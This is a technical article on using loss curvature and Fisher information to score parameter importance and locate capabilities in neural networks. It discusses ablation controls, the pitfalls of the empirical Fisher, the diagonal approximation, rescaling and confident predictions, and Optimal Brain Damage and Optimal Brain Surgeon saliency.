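# Curvature and Fisher information as guides to where a neural network's functions lie in its parameters

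## What it means to locate a capability in a network's parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A parameter's importance score is meant to measure how much the network's performance on some data depends on that parameter. Several widely used scores come from the Hessian, which describes how sharply the network's error curves as the parameters change, or from Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to the parameters.

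Engineers first used such scores to shrink networks. Researchers have since also used them to locate functions. If a parameter scores high on arithmetic problems, they take it to be one of the parameters that implement arithmetic. This is a claim of localisation, which means that an identifiable, limited set of parameters (or of directions in weight space) implements a particular capability. Much practical work depends on such claims. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that model editing and some safety interventions assume a modular network, in which one can change a single function without affecting the others.

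### Parameters, loss and training

A deep network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, written as a single list $\theta$.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a network that assigns probabilities to possible answers, the usual loss is the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the examples, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the correct answer. An example's term in this average is about 0.01 if the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, and about 0.69 if it gives a probability of 0.5.

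The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises if that parameter increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Training repeatedly moves every parameter a small step against its slope. For example, suppose a network with one parameter $w$ predicts $y$ as $wx$, and it is trained on a single example with $x = 2$ and $y = 6$. With squared error, the loss is $(2w-6)^2$. At $w = 1$ the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so a step of one tenth of the slope moves $w$ to 2.6, where the loss is 0.64. Further steps bring $w$ toward 3, where the loss and slope are both zero.

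At a minimum of the average loss, the slope is zero for every parameter, so the slope cannot be used to rank them. Scores for trained networks therefore measure how the loss curves around the minimum. Training can end at many different minima that perform equally well, so a claim about where a capability lies applies to one particular trained network.

Language models usually go through two stages of training. Pre-training on a task with plentiful data gives the network general knowledge, and fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower task. Subtracting a parameter's pre-trained value from its fine-tuned value gives the change that fine-tuning made to it.

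### Where the scores came from

The oldest of these scores comes from pruning, the removal of parameters from a trained network. Around 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a parameter as the change in the training objective when that parameter is deleted, and estimated it from second derivatives. They wanted smaller networks that would generalise better from limited data. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* presented a rival method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, and warned against simply deleting the smallest weights, since small weights can be necessary for low error. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, later applied Fisher information to continual learning, in which one network learns several tasks in turn. They used it to hold weights near their old values when those weights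 mattered to an earlier task. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, used it to decide how much each model's parameter values should count when several models are averaged into one.

None of these uses requires a high-scoring parameter to implement any function. A pruning score works if the deletions it recommends do little harm to performance, and a continual-learning score works if the network retains the old task. But researchers can easily move from describing these scores to making claims about function. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took a small overlap between two tasks' Fisher information to mean that the tasks "depend on different sets of weights". Matena and Raffel reasoned that a parameter with a small Fisher value hardly affects the model's outputs and is therefore relatively unimportant to its behaviour. Both inferences are plausible, and both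 go from a local measurement to a claim about what the network uses.

### Sensitivity, need and mechanism

Descriptions of a parameter as "important" often conflate three claims. The first is that the loss is sensitive to the parameter, meaning that a small change in its value raises the loss. The second is that the task depends on the parameter, so that performance collapses without it. The third and most ambitious is that the parameter is part of the task's mechanism. This means that it takes part in the computation that produces the answer, and that an accurate account of how the network does the task would have to mention it.

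A network's loss can be sensitive to small changes in a weight that the network barely needs. Suppose the loss depends on a weight as $100(w - 0.01)^2$ and training has put the weight at its best value, 0.01. The loss rises steeply on either side, so shifting the weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the loss. But setting the weight to zero shifts it by only 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the loss. The opposite can also happen. If a unit works whenever its weight exceeds 0.5, and the trained weight is 2, small changes to the weight have no effect, but setting it to zero stops the unit from working. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call gradient-based importance inherently local because behaviour near the trained values of a strongly non-linear model can be a poor guide to what happens when a part is removed.

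A task can also need a component that is not part of a mechanism specific to that task. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* illustrates this with a chip that runs video games. Suppose that removing one transistor stops Donkey Kong and no other game. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and Donkey Kong happens to rely on that one, so the result does not show that the transistor is specific to the game.

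A part can also belong to the mechanism without being needed, because the system has a second way of producing the same result. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, degeneracy forced them to accept that there may be no brain area that is both necessary and sufficient for any behavioural function.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

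Mechanism is hard to test directly, so researchers test for properties that a mechanism ought to have. To ablate a set of parameters is to replace their trained values with reference values, such as zero, and measure what the network can no longer do. Write $\theta$ for the trained values, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference values, and $m$ for a mask with a 1 at each selected parameter and a 0 elsewhere. Two altered networks follow, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry:

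- selected parameters ablated: $(1-m)\odot\theta + m\odot\theta_{\text{ref}}$
- only the selected parameters kept: $m\odot\theta + (1-m)\odot\theta_{\text{ref}}$

A set of parameters is **necessary** for a capability if ablating the set removes the capability. It is **sufficient** if a network that keeps only the set still has the capability. It is **specific** if ablating it harms the target capability much more than it harms others.

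A hypothetical network with six parameters shows that these properties need not occur together. Each parameter has a trained value of 1 and a reference value of 0. A score of 1 on a task means every answer is right.

- Addition scores $u \times v \times (0.8 + 0.2t)$. Here $u$ reads digits, $v$ adds them, and $t$ handles carrying, which a fifth of the sums require.
- Multiplication scores $u \times w$, so it uses the same digit reader.
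- Spelling scores $r + s$, up to a maximum of 1. Either parameter does the whole job.

| Parameter | Addition when it is ablated | Multiplication when it is ablated | Spelling when it is ablated | Target task when only it is kept | Property it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | addition: 0 | necessary for addition |
| $r$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | spelling: 1 | sufficient for spelling |
| $t$ | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | addition: 0 | specific to addition |

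Removing parameter $u$ eliminates both addition and multiplication, but $u$ alone cannot add. Parameter $r$ alone produces perfect spelling, but removing it does no harm because $s$ compensates. Removing $t$ makes a fifth of the addition answers wrong and does not affect the other tasks, but the network can still add, and $t$ alone cannot perform any task.

In this network, no set of parameters has all three properties for addition. A sufficient set must include the digit reader, but ablating the digit reader also destroys multiplication. Real networks also share parts between functions, so failing to find a set that passes every test does not necessarily mean the score is flawed.

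The verdicts also depend on experimental conditions. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* argues that when a behaviour survives the loss of a brain area, this shows only that the area is dispensable under the conditions tested, not that it never matters. In the invented network, $r$ is dispensable as long as $s$ is intact.

Tasks also differ in how fragile they are, which makes specificity harder to judge. If long division fails after almost any damage and spelling rarely does, a set chosen at random will look specific to long division. Neuropsychologists guard against this by looking for a double dissociation, in which one lesion disrupts function X but spares Y, and another disrupts Y but spares X. Li and Subramani use a related measure for parts of language models. They take the accuracy a task loses when its own set is ablated and subtract the average accuracy it loses when other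 tasks' sets are ablated. If long division loses 40 points without its own set and an average of 38 without the others, the difference is 2 points, so its own set matters little more to it than the others do.

### The value that replaces a parameter

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer the function of a brain region from the deficit that follows damage to it. Ablation requires choosing a value to replace the original one. For a single weight, zero is a natural choice because it removes the connection. Le Cun and colleagues defined deletion as setting the parameter to zero and freezing it there. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes that the output of a larger component has no such neutral value, and researchers use zero, the component's mean output over many inputs, or its output on some other input.

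A unit whose output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1 carries almost no information about the input, but the next layer has adapted to receiving about 5. Replacing the output with its mean has little effect, but replacing it with zero gives the next layer a signal it never received in training, so performance may collapse. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which is the loss of information that the part carried, from spoofing, which is the harm done by false or incoherent information that the replacement introduces. To reduce spoofing, they use whichever constant gives the ablated model the lowest loss. Any extra harm under another constant is then spoofing.

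A bad replacement value can make a part look necessary when it is not. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this objection to earlier claims of a "language network" inside language models, and adds that researchers must also show that removing the parts harms language selectively. Tests of sufficiency can overstate how well the selected parts work, because setting everything else to zero also removes the parts that were pushing against the correct answer. That answer can then come out stronger than in the intact model.

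In a fine-tuned model, the reference value for a parameter can be its pre-trained value instead of zero. Resetting a connection to its pre-trained value tests whether the network can work without what fine-tuning did to that connection, rather than without the connection itself. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, used the pre-trained values because they wanted to find skills that fine-tuning had added. Suppose the invented network could already read digits, multiply and spell before fine-tuning, when only $v$ and $t$ were zero. Relative to those pre-trained values, the pair $v$ and $t$ is necessary, sufficient and specific for addition, although no set met all three conditions relative to zero. The set doesn't need to include the digit reader, because the reference network already contains it. A claim that a set of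 parameters suffices for a skill is therefore incomplete unless it names the reference.

### Matched random sets

Removing any part of a network reduces its capacity, so performance drops somewhat even if that part had nothing to do with the task. A localisation claim therefore needs, at least, a comparison with removing a random set of the same size. Li and Subramani draw the random set from components outside the selected set, matching it in number and type. They measure necessity as the accuracy after the random ablation minus the accuracy after the selected one, divided by the accuracy of the intact model. If accuracy is 90 per cent for the intact model, 80 per cent after the random ablation and 35 per cent after the selected one, necessity is 0.5. If the random ablation had also reduced accuracy to 35 per cent, necessity would be zero despite the large drop.

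For individual weights, the random set should also have the same distribution over layers as the selected set. A thousand weights make up 10% of a layer with 10,000 weights but only 0.01% of a layer with ten million. If a score favours small layers, removing the weights it selects will do more damage than removing weights scattered over the whole network, and the difference may not show which weights within a layer matter. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) introduced a suitable shuffle for pruned networks, which keeps the number of surviving weights in each layer but randomizes their positions.

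Weight magnitude is another confounder. Setting a weight of 2 to zero changes it two hundred times as much as setting a weight of 0.01 to zero. If a score ranks large weights highly, this is part of why zeroing the weights it selects does more damage than zeroing random ones. A stricter control uses random weights of about the same magnitude as the selected ones. Even if zeroing the selected weights does more damage than this control, those weights may be critical to every task, so the comparison with other tasks is still necessary.

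### Why agreement between scores is not a test

Unless the true ranking is known, a correlation between a new importance score and an established one shows only that their rankings are similar. Researchers may be tempted to rely on this check because ablations take a lot of compute. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) criticizes its use for methods that rank the words of an input by importance, and the same objection applies to rankings of parameters. A low correlation is also weak evidence against the new score, since several different rankings may each be faithful to part of what the model does.

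Parameter scores can also agree because they are computed from the same quantities. Suppose one score squares each parameter's gradient and another takes the gradient's absolute value. On a single example, they rank the parameters identically in any network, because squaring preserves the order of absolute values. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that either score finds the parameters behind a capability. To test that, a researcher has to intervene on the network or use a model in which those parameters are already known.

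## Loss curvature and Fisher information as measures of sensitivity

Curvature scores estimate how much a network depends on each parameter by approximating the loss near the trained values with a quadratic function. This covers every parameter at once, whereas changing the parameters one at a time and measuring the loss would take a billion measurements for a network with a billion parameters.

### The second-order expansion

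Let $\delta$ be a change to the trained values $\theta$, with one entry per parameter. To second order, the loss after the change is

$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

$L(\theta)$ is the loss before the change. The next term, $g^\top\delta$, uses the gradient $g$. It multiplies each parameter's slope by that parameter's change and adds up the results. This sum would be the whole change in loss if the slopes stayed constant, and the last term corrects for changes in the slopes. The Hessian $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which parameter $i$'s slope changes as parameter $j$ moves, so the diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the rate at which the slope changes as parameter $i$ itself moves. The expansion omits higher-order terms, which are negligible for small changes but not always for large ones.

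At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the Hessian term remains. If only parameter $i$ changes, by $\delta_i$, the predicted rise in loss is $\tfrac12 H_{ii}\delta_i^2$. The loss $(2w-6)^2$ from the earlier training example has a second derivative of 8. Moving $w$ from its best value, 3, to 3.1 raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 8 \times 0.01 = 0.04$. The prediction is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

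Researchers who study a capability usually compute the loss only on data for that capability. A network at a minimum of its overall training loss may not be at a minimum of its loss on arithmetic problems, for example. The gradient of the arithmetic loss may not be zero, and some diagonal entries of its Hessian may be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as measures of importance. This is one reason to prefer the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian whose diagonal entries are never negative under the usual losses.

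### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Parameters affect the loss in two stages. The network turns an input into an output $f$, and the loss function compares this output with the label $y$. For a single output and the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the Hessian splits accordingly:

$$H = \frac1N\sum_n \nabla f_n \nabla f_n^\top \;+\; \frac1N\sum_n (f_n-y_n)\,\nabla^2 f_n .$$

The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, the Hessian that the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the parameters. The second sum contains the curvature of the outputs, multiplied by the network's errors. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) gives the form of $G$ for other losses, $G = \frac1N\sum_n J_n^\top H_L J_n$, where $J_n$ contains the derivative of every output with respect to every parameter and $H_L$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs.

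If a model's output is $w^2$, its slope at $w=1$ is 2, so the Gauss-Newton value is 4 whatever the label is. If the label is 1, the error is zero and the Hessian is also 4. If the label is 3, the error is −2 and the output's second derivative is 2, so the Hessian is $4-4=0$. If the label is 4, the Hessian is −2. The two matrices agree when the model fits the data, but otherwise they can differ even in sign. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, prove a general bound on the difference. The bound shrinks with the errors and reaches zero when the network fits every example perfectly.

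In some networks, the diagonals of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix agree even when the fit is poor. Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(z,0)$, as their non-linear step. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) notes that a ReLU unit's output has no curvature with respect to its own incoming weights away from the kink at $z=0$. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (Botev, Ritter and Barber, 2017) shows that in feedforward ReLU networks, the two matrices have the same entries within each layer, including the diagonal, wherever the derivatives exist.

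The whole matrices can differ in ReLU networks, although Martens writes that they coincide. If a unit contributes $v\max(wx,0)$ to the output and is active, the mixed derivative with respect to $v$ and $w$ is $x$, not zero, so the matrices' entries for pairs of weights in different layers can differ.

### Fisher information

For a network that assigns probabilities to answers, the Fisher information is

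$$F = \frac1N\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x_n)}\!\left[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x_n)\;\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x_n)^\top\right].$$

To estimate the Fisher information matrix $F$, one draws an answer to an input from the network's own predicted probabilities, computes the gradient of that answer's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and takes the outer product of the gradient with itself. The average of these matrices over many inputs and answers estimates $F$. Each diagonal entry is the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to one parameter.

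For example, suppose a model with one weight $w$ and input 1 gives "yes" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, and $p$ is 0.8. The slope of the log-probability with respect to $w$ is 0.2 for "yes" and −0.8 for "no". Weighting the squared slopes by the model's own probabilities gives a Fisher information of $0.8\times0.04 + 0.2\times0.64 = 0.16$, which equals $p(1-p)$.

Martens explains that a small change $\delta$ to the parameters moves the network's predictions by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. $F$ does not depend on the labels in the data, so a parameter can have high Fisher information on a set of arithmetic problems because it strongly influences wrong answers.

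### When Fisher information and the Hessian agree

The connection to the loss requires a loss of the form $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, and it takes four steps.

1. With this loss, $H$ is the average of $-\nabla^2\log p$ over the inputs and the labels in the data.
2. Differentiating the logarithm twice gives $-\nabla^2\log p = \nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^\top - \nabla^2 p/p$.
3. Now average over labels drawn from the model instead. Each label has probability $p$, which cancels the denominator of $\nabla^2 p/p$ and leaves the sum of $\nabla^2 p$ over all labels. The probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is zero.
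4. What remains is the average of $\nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^\top$, which is $F$.

So $F$ and $H$ average the same matrix, $F$ over labels drawn from the model and $H$ over the labels in the data. They agree if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels and there is enough data. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes this match as an ideal that training approaches near the optimum. The argument needs second derivatives, so Soen and Sun, in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, restrict it to networks with smooth activation functions.

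A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Martens shows that the Fisher information matrix $F$ then equals the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, because the curvature of the log-likelihood loss with respect to the logits does not depend on the label. The same holds for squared error if one treats the output as the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1. In these cases, $F$ differs from the Hessian $H$ only by the error-weighted curvature of the outputs. In the model with output $w^2$, the Fisher information is 4 for all three labels, while the Hessian is 4, 0 or −2.

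Together with Botev and colleagues' result, this means that a feedforward ReLU classifier has the same diagonal for both matrices wherever the derivatives exist, however poor its predictions are. The equality is only approximate for language models, because they have attention layers, whose outputs are not piecewise linear in their weights. If a researcher measures a capability with a different loss, such as the difference between two logits, the four steps do not apply, and Fisher information may be a poor guide to that loss.

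### The empirical Fisher

Many implementations replace the labels drawn from the model with the labels in the data:

$$\tilde F = \frac1N\sum_n \nabla\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\;\nabla\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)^\top .$$

This is the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, despite its name, it is not a sampled estimate of $F$, because the labels do not come from the model's distribution. In the yes-or-no model, the squared slope is 0.04 for "yes" and 0.64 for "no". If 80 per cent of the labels are "yes", the empirical Fisher is 0.16, which equals the Fisher information. If all the labels are "yes", the empirical Fisher is 0.04, while the Fisher information and the Hessian are still 0.16.

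Kunstner and colleagues argue that a good fit to the data does not by itself make the two matrices converge, as defenders of the empirical Fisher suggest it does. The model must also be able to represent the true distribution of labels, and there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to recover that distribution. Deep networks are flexible enough to meet the first condition but tend to fail the second. They can fit their training data almost perfectly, which brings each example's gradient close to zero. The empirical Fisher then approaches zero too, while the Hessian generally does not.

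High classification accuracy does not guarantee a reliable empirical Fisher either. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression to data that violated the model's assumption that both classes have the same spread. They found that the empirical Fisher could then be arbitrarily wrong, even at the minimum and with plenty of data. These models still classified at least 85 per cent of examples correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the model whose assumption held.

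For importance scores, the choice of labels also changes how much each example counts. Under squared error, the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution to $F$ by the squared error, so an example with an error of 1 counts a hundred times as much as one with an error of 0.1. In classification, examples similarly count less as the probability of the correct answer approaches 1, because the gradient shrinks. An empirical Fisher score for arithmetic may therefore depend mostly on the problems the network gets wrong.

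Kunstner and colleagues suggest reading the matrix $\tilde F$ as a measure of gradient noise instead of curvature. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of the examples cancel out, so each diagonal entry of $\tilde F$ is the variance of those gradients for one parameter. A high value means that different examples give that parameter large gradients of opposite sign.

Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, report that the empirical Fisher is still popular as a measure of parameter importance because it takes less computation. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, finds that it is also common in continual learning. But Kunstner and colleagues note that drawing one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher requires.

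In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. They motivated their score with the KL expansion, which supports the true Fisher, but computed the empirical Fisher. They used this score to rank about 1.35 million internal units on grade-school mathematics problems. Zeroing the top 12 reduced accuracy on such problems from 35.9 to 0.8 per cent. The score had clearly found units that the model needed, although accuracy on coding also fell, from 28.6 to 10.7 per cent. The support for the ranking therefore comes from this ablation rather than from the derivation.

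### What the diagonal leaves out

A full curvature matrix for a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries. Botev and colleagues calculate that even the entries for a single layer about a thousand units wide would take up several terabytes. Most importance scores therefore use the diagonal approximation, which keeps one number per parameter and sets all interactions between parameters to zero.

Suppose a model's output is $w_1+w_2$, both weights are 1 and the label is 2. With the loss $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, all four entries of the Hessian are 1. The quadratic expansion is exact here, so any error in a diagonal approximation comes from dropping the off-diagonal entries.

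| Change | Actual rise in loss | Rise predicted from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Set $w_1$ to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set both weights to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Raise $w_1$ by 1 and lower $w_2$ by 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal is enough for changes to a single weight. It underestimates the damage when changes to two weights reinforce each other and overestimates it when they offset each other. Li and colleagues say that diagonal entries reflect each parameter's impact on the output only if one treats the parameters as independent. Localisation claims usually concern sets of parameters, for which the off-diagonal entries can matter a lot. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses these entries for pruning, and K-FAC keeps a compressed form of the interactions within each layer.

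### Confident predictions

Curvature scores are local, so they can mislead badly when a network is confident. In the earlier model with one weight, the input and label are both 1, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ is the probability of the correct answer. If training raises $p$ to 0.999, the weight is $\ln 999 \approx 6.91$. The Fisher information is then $0.999\times0.001\approx0.001$, compared with 0.25 at $p=0.5$. The Hessian has the same value because the logit is linear in the weight.

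Setting the weight to zero returns the prediction to 0.5 and raises the loss from 0.001 to 0.693, an increase of about 0.69. The quadratic expansion predicts an increase of only about 0.03, with $0.001\times6.91\approx0.007$ from the gradient term and $\tfrac12\times0.001\times6.91^2\approx0.024$ from the curvature term.

| Probability of correct answer | Weight | Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Predicted rise when weight is zeroed | Actual rise |
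|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

As the model becomes more confident, deleting the weight does more damage, but both the Fisher information and the predicted damage fall. Ranking the three cases by either measure would therefore reverse their correct order. This happens because the loss is nearly flat around 6.91 and becomes steep only as the weight approaches zero, which the expansion does not capture. The Fisher value is right for small changes, as lowering the weight by 0.1 adds only about 0.0001 to the loss.

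The effect also occurs in models with more than one weight. Soen and Sun show that, for a given input, a parameter's diagonal Fisher entry combines the slopes of the logits with respect to that parameter and the covariance of the predicted distribution. In a classifier, the entry is at most the sum of the squared slopes multiplied by $1-\sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. If one class has a probability of 0.999, this factor is below 0.002. So when a classifier is nearly certain about an input, each parameter has low Fisher information for that input unless the logits are very sensitive to the parameter.

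Averages over a dataset therefore give more weight to the inputs about which the network is unsure. Suppose the logits are equally sensitive on 100 yes-or-no problems, and the network is 99.9 per cent sure on 99 of them and undecided on the last. That one problem accounts for about 70 per cent of the total. A behaviour the network has learned confidently can thus seem much less important than one it has only half learned.

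### Rescaling a unit

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. If that factor is 10, dividing the unit's outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change exactly, so the network computes the same function.

The rescaling still changes its curvature scores. An incoming weight now has to move 10 times as far to have the same effect, so its gradient is a tenth of what it was and its Fisher information, which averages squared gradients, is a hundredth. For an outgoing weight, the gradient rises tenfold and the Fisher information a hundredfold. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) derive the same result for the Hessian in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. If the rescaling factor is $\alpha$, the entries for the incoming weights shrink by a factor of $\alpha^2$ and those for the outgoing weights grow by the same factor.

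If a unit has input 1, incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1, and we treat its output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, both weights have a Fisher information of 1. The rescaling changes the weights to 10 and 0.1, and their Fisher information to 0.01 and 100. The outgoing weight's Fisher information is now ten thousand times the incoming weight's, although setting either weight to zero still makes the unit's output zero.

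Dinh and colleagues asked whether flat minima generalise better, and showed that rescaling a network's parameters can make its loss curvature arbitrarily large without changing its function. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) demonstrates this on a two-layer ReLU network. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) and *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) each propose a measure of curvature that rescaling does not affect, but these measures give one number for the whole network, so they cannot rank its parameters.

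For scores of individual parameters, the test gives the following results:

| Score | Incoming weight, multiplied by 10 | Outgoing weight, divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 10 times larger | 10 times smaller |
| Gradient magnitude | 10 times smaller | 10 times larger |
| Diagonal of the Hessian, Fisher or empirical Fisher | 100 times smaller | 100 times larger |
| Gradient times weight | unchanged | unchanged |
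| Any of these diagonals times squared weight | unchanged | unchanged |
| Measured rise in loss when the weight is zeroed | unchanged | unchanged |

Multiplying the Fisher information by the squared weight gives a measure of sensitivity to proportional changes. The rescaling leaves this product unchanged, because changing a weight by 1 per cent has the same effect on the output before and after it. The saliency formula in Optimal Brain Damage has the same form, with the Hessian in place of the Fisher information.

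Rescaling also leaves some comparisons of raw Fisher values unchanged. It multiplies the Fisher values of all of a unit's incoming weights by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The ratio of a single parameter's Fisher information on arithmetic to its Fisher information on spelling also stays the same. Rankings across different units or layers can change, because each unit can have its own scaling factor. Scores that multiply curvature by the squared parameter change from pre-training to fine-tuning stay the same only if both versions of the network are rescaled in the same way.

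Training may settle on a sensible scale by itself. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss, penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the example this sum is 2 before the rescaling and about 100 after it, so weight decay favours the balanced version. But the scale then depends on how the network was trained, and a different training recipe could produce the same function with different scores.

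The problem also extends beyond ReLU networks. In the subnetworks that He and colleagues studied, multiplying a unit's weights in one of the two incoming matrices by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling would change the unit's rank, because their score averages the empirical Fisher over the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Their ablation result does not depend on the scale, because zeroing the unit has the same effect before and after rescaling.

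A score that passes the rescaling test can still fail on confident predictions. In the one-weight logistic model, Fisher information times squared weight falls from 0.43 to 0.05 as the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.9 to 0.999, even though zeroing the weight then raises the loss by more. Of the scores in the table, only the measured rise in loss is correct in both cases, but it requires a separate evaluation for every parameter or set of parameters.

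## Deletion saliency in Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Deleting a parameter moves it a known distance, from its trained value to zero. Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) combines that distance with the curvature to estimate how much the loss will rise if every other parameter stays fixed. Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) estimates the rise when the other parameters are adjusted to keep it as small as possible. The two estimates can rank the same parameters in opposite orders. This matters for localisation because a network may depend heavily on a parameter that it would hardly need after a small adjustment to the others.

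### The Optimal Brain Damage score

Le Cun and colleagues simplified the second-order expansion of the change in loss, $g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, with three assumptions, which they named:

- The "extremal" assumption is that training has converged to a minimum, which removes the first term.
- The "quadratic" assumption is that the loss stays close to quadratic over the whole distance the parameters move.
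- The "diagonal" assumption is that deleting several parameters does as much damage as the separate deletions added together, so the off-diagonal entries of $H$ don't matter.

Only the terms $\tfrac12 H_{qq}\delta_q^2$ remain. Deleting parameter $q$ means setting $\delta_q=-\theta_q$, so its saliency is

$$s_q^{\text{OBD}}=\tfrac12 H_{qq}\,\theta_q^2 .$$

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 8 and a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.5 both have a saliency of 1. The second estimate is less reliable because deleting that weight moves it four times as far, and the loss can depart further from a quadratic over that distance.

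Le Cun and colleagues trained a network, computed each parameter's saliency, deleted some of the parameters with the lowest saliency, retrained the network and repeated. Their method finds all the diagonal second derivatives in a backward pass that takes about as much computation as the gradient. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* that although the published formula contains the Hessian, the method uses the Gauss-Newton matrix in practice.

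Replacing the Hessian with Fisher information gives the Fisher pruning score, $\tfrac12F_{qq}\theta_q^2$. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) reports that Fisher information alone did worse than weight magnitude alone in three of four comparisons, and much worse on a transformer. The gain came from combining the two. A map of raw Fisher values therefore omits the weight magnitudes needed to predict deletion damage.

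The same work derives the combination from a distance between the original and pruned networks, calculated by integrating the Fisher information along the path between them. If the Fisher information is constant along the path, the distance for one parameter is $|\theta_q|\sqrt{F_{qq}}$, which gives the same ranking as the Fisher pruning score. If it varies, the integral can correct the score. In the confident logistic model, the full distance rises from 0.93 to 1.51 as the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.9 to 0.999, while the constant-information formula falls from 0.66 to 0.22.

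### The Optimal Brain Surgeon score

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the extremal and quadratic assumptions but dropped the diagonal one. They also allowed the surviving weights to change. Let $e_q$ be the vector with a 1 at position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The problem is to find the change $\delta$ that deletes weight $q$ at the lowest cost:

$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_q^\top\delta+\theta_q=0 .$$

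The constraint says that weight $q$ must end at zero. The solution takes four steps.

1. Add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$, which gives $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta+\lambda(e_q^\top\delta+\theta_q)$.
2. Set the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero. This gives $H\delta+\lambda e_q=0$, so $\delta=-\lambda H^{-1}e_q$.
3. Substitute this into the constraint, which gives $\lambda=\theta_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$.
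4. Substitute $\lambda$ back into the formula for $\delta$ and into the cost.

The results are the compensating update and the saliency:

$$\delta=-\frac{\theta_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,\qquad s_q^{\text{OBS}}=\frac{\theta_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}} .$$

If $H$ is diagonal, $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is $1/H_{qq}$, the update changes no other weight, and the saliency is the same as in OBD. Otherwise, $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is the curvature along weight $q$ when the other weights are adjusted to minimize the error as it changes. At a minimum where $H$ is invertible, this is at most $H_{qq}$, so the OBS saliency is at most the OBD saliency.

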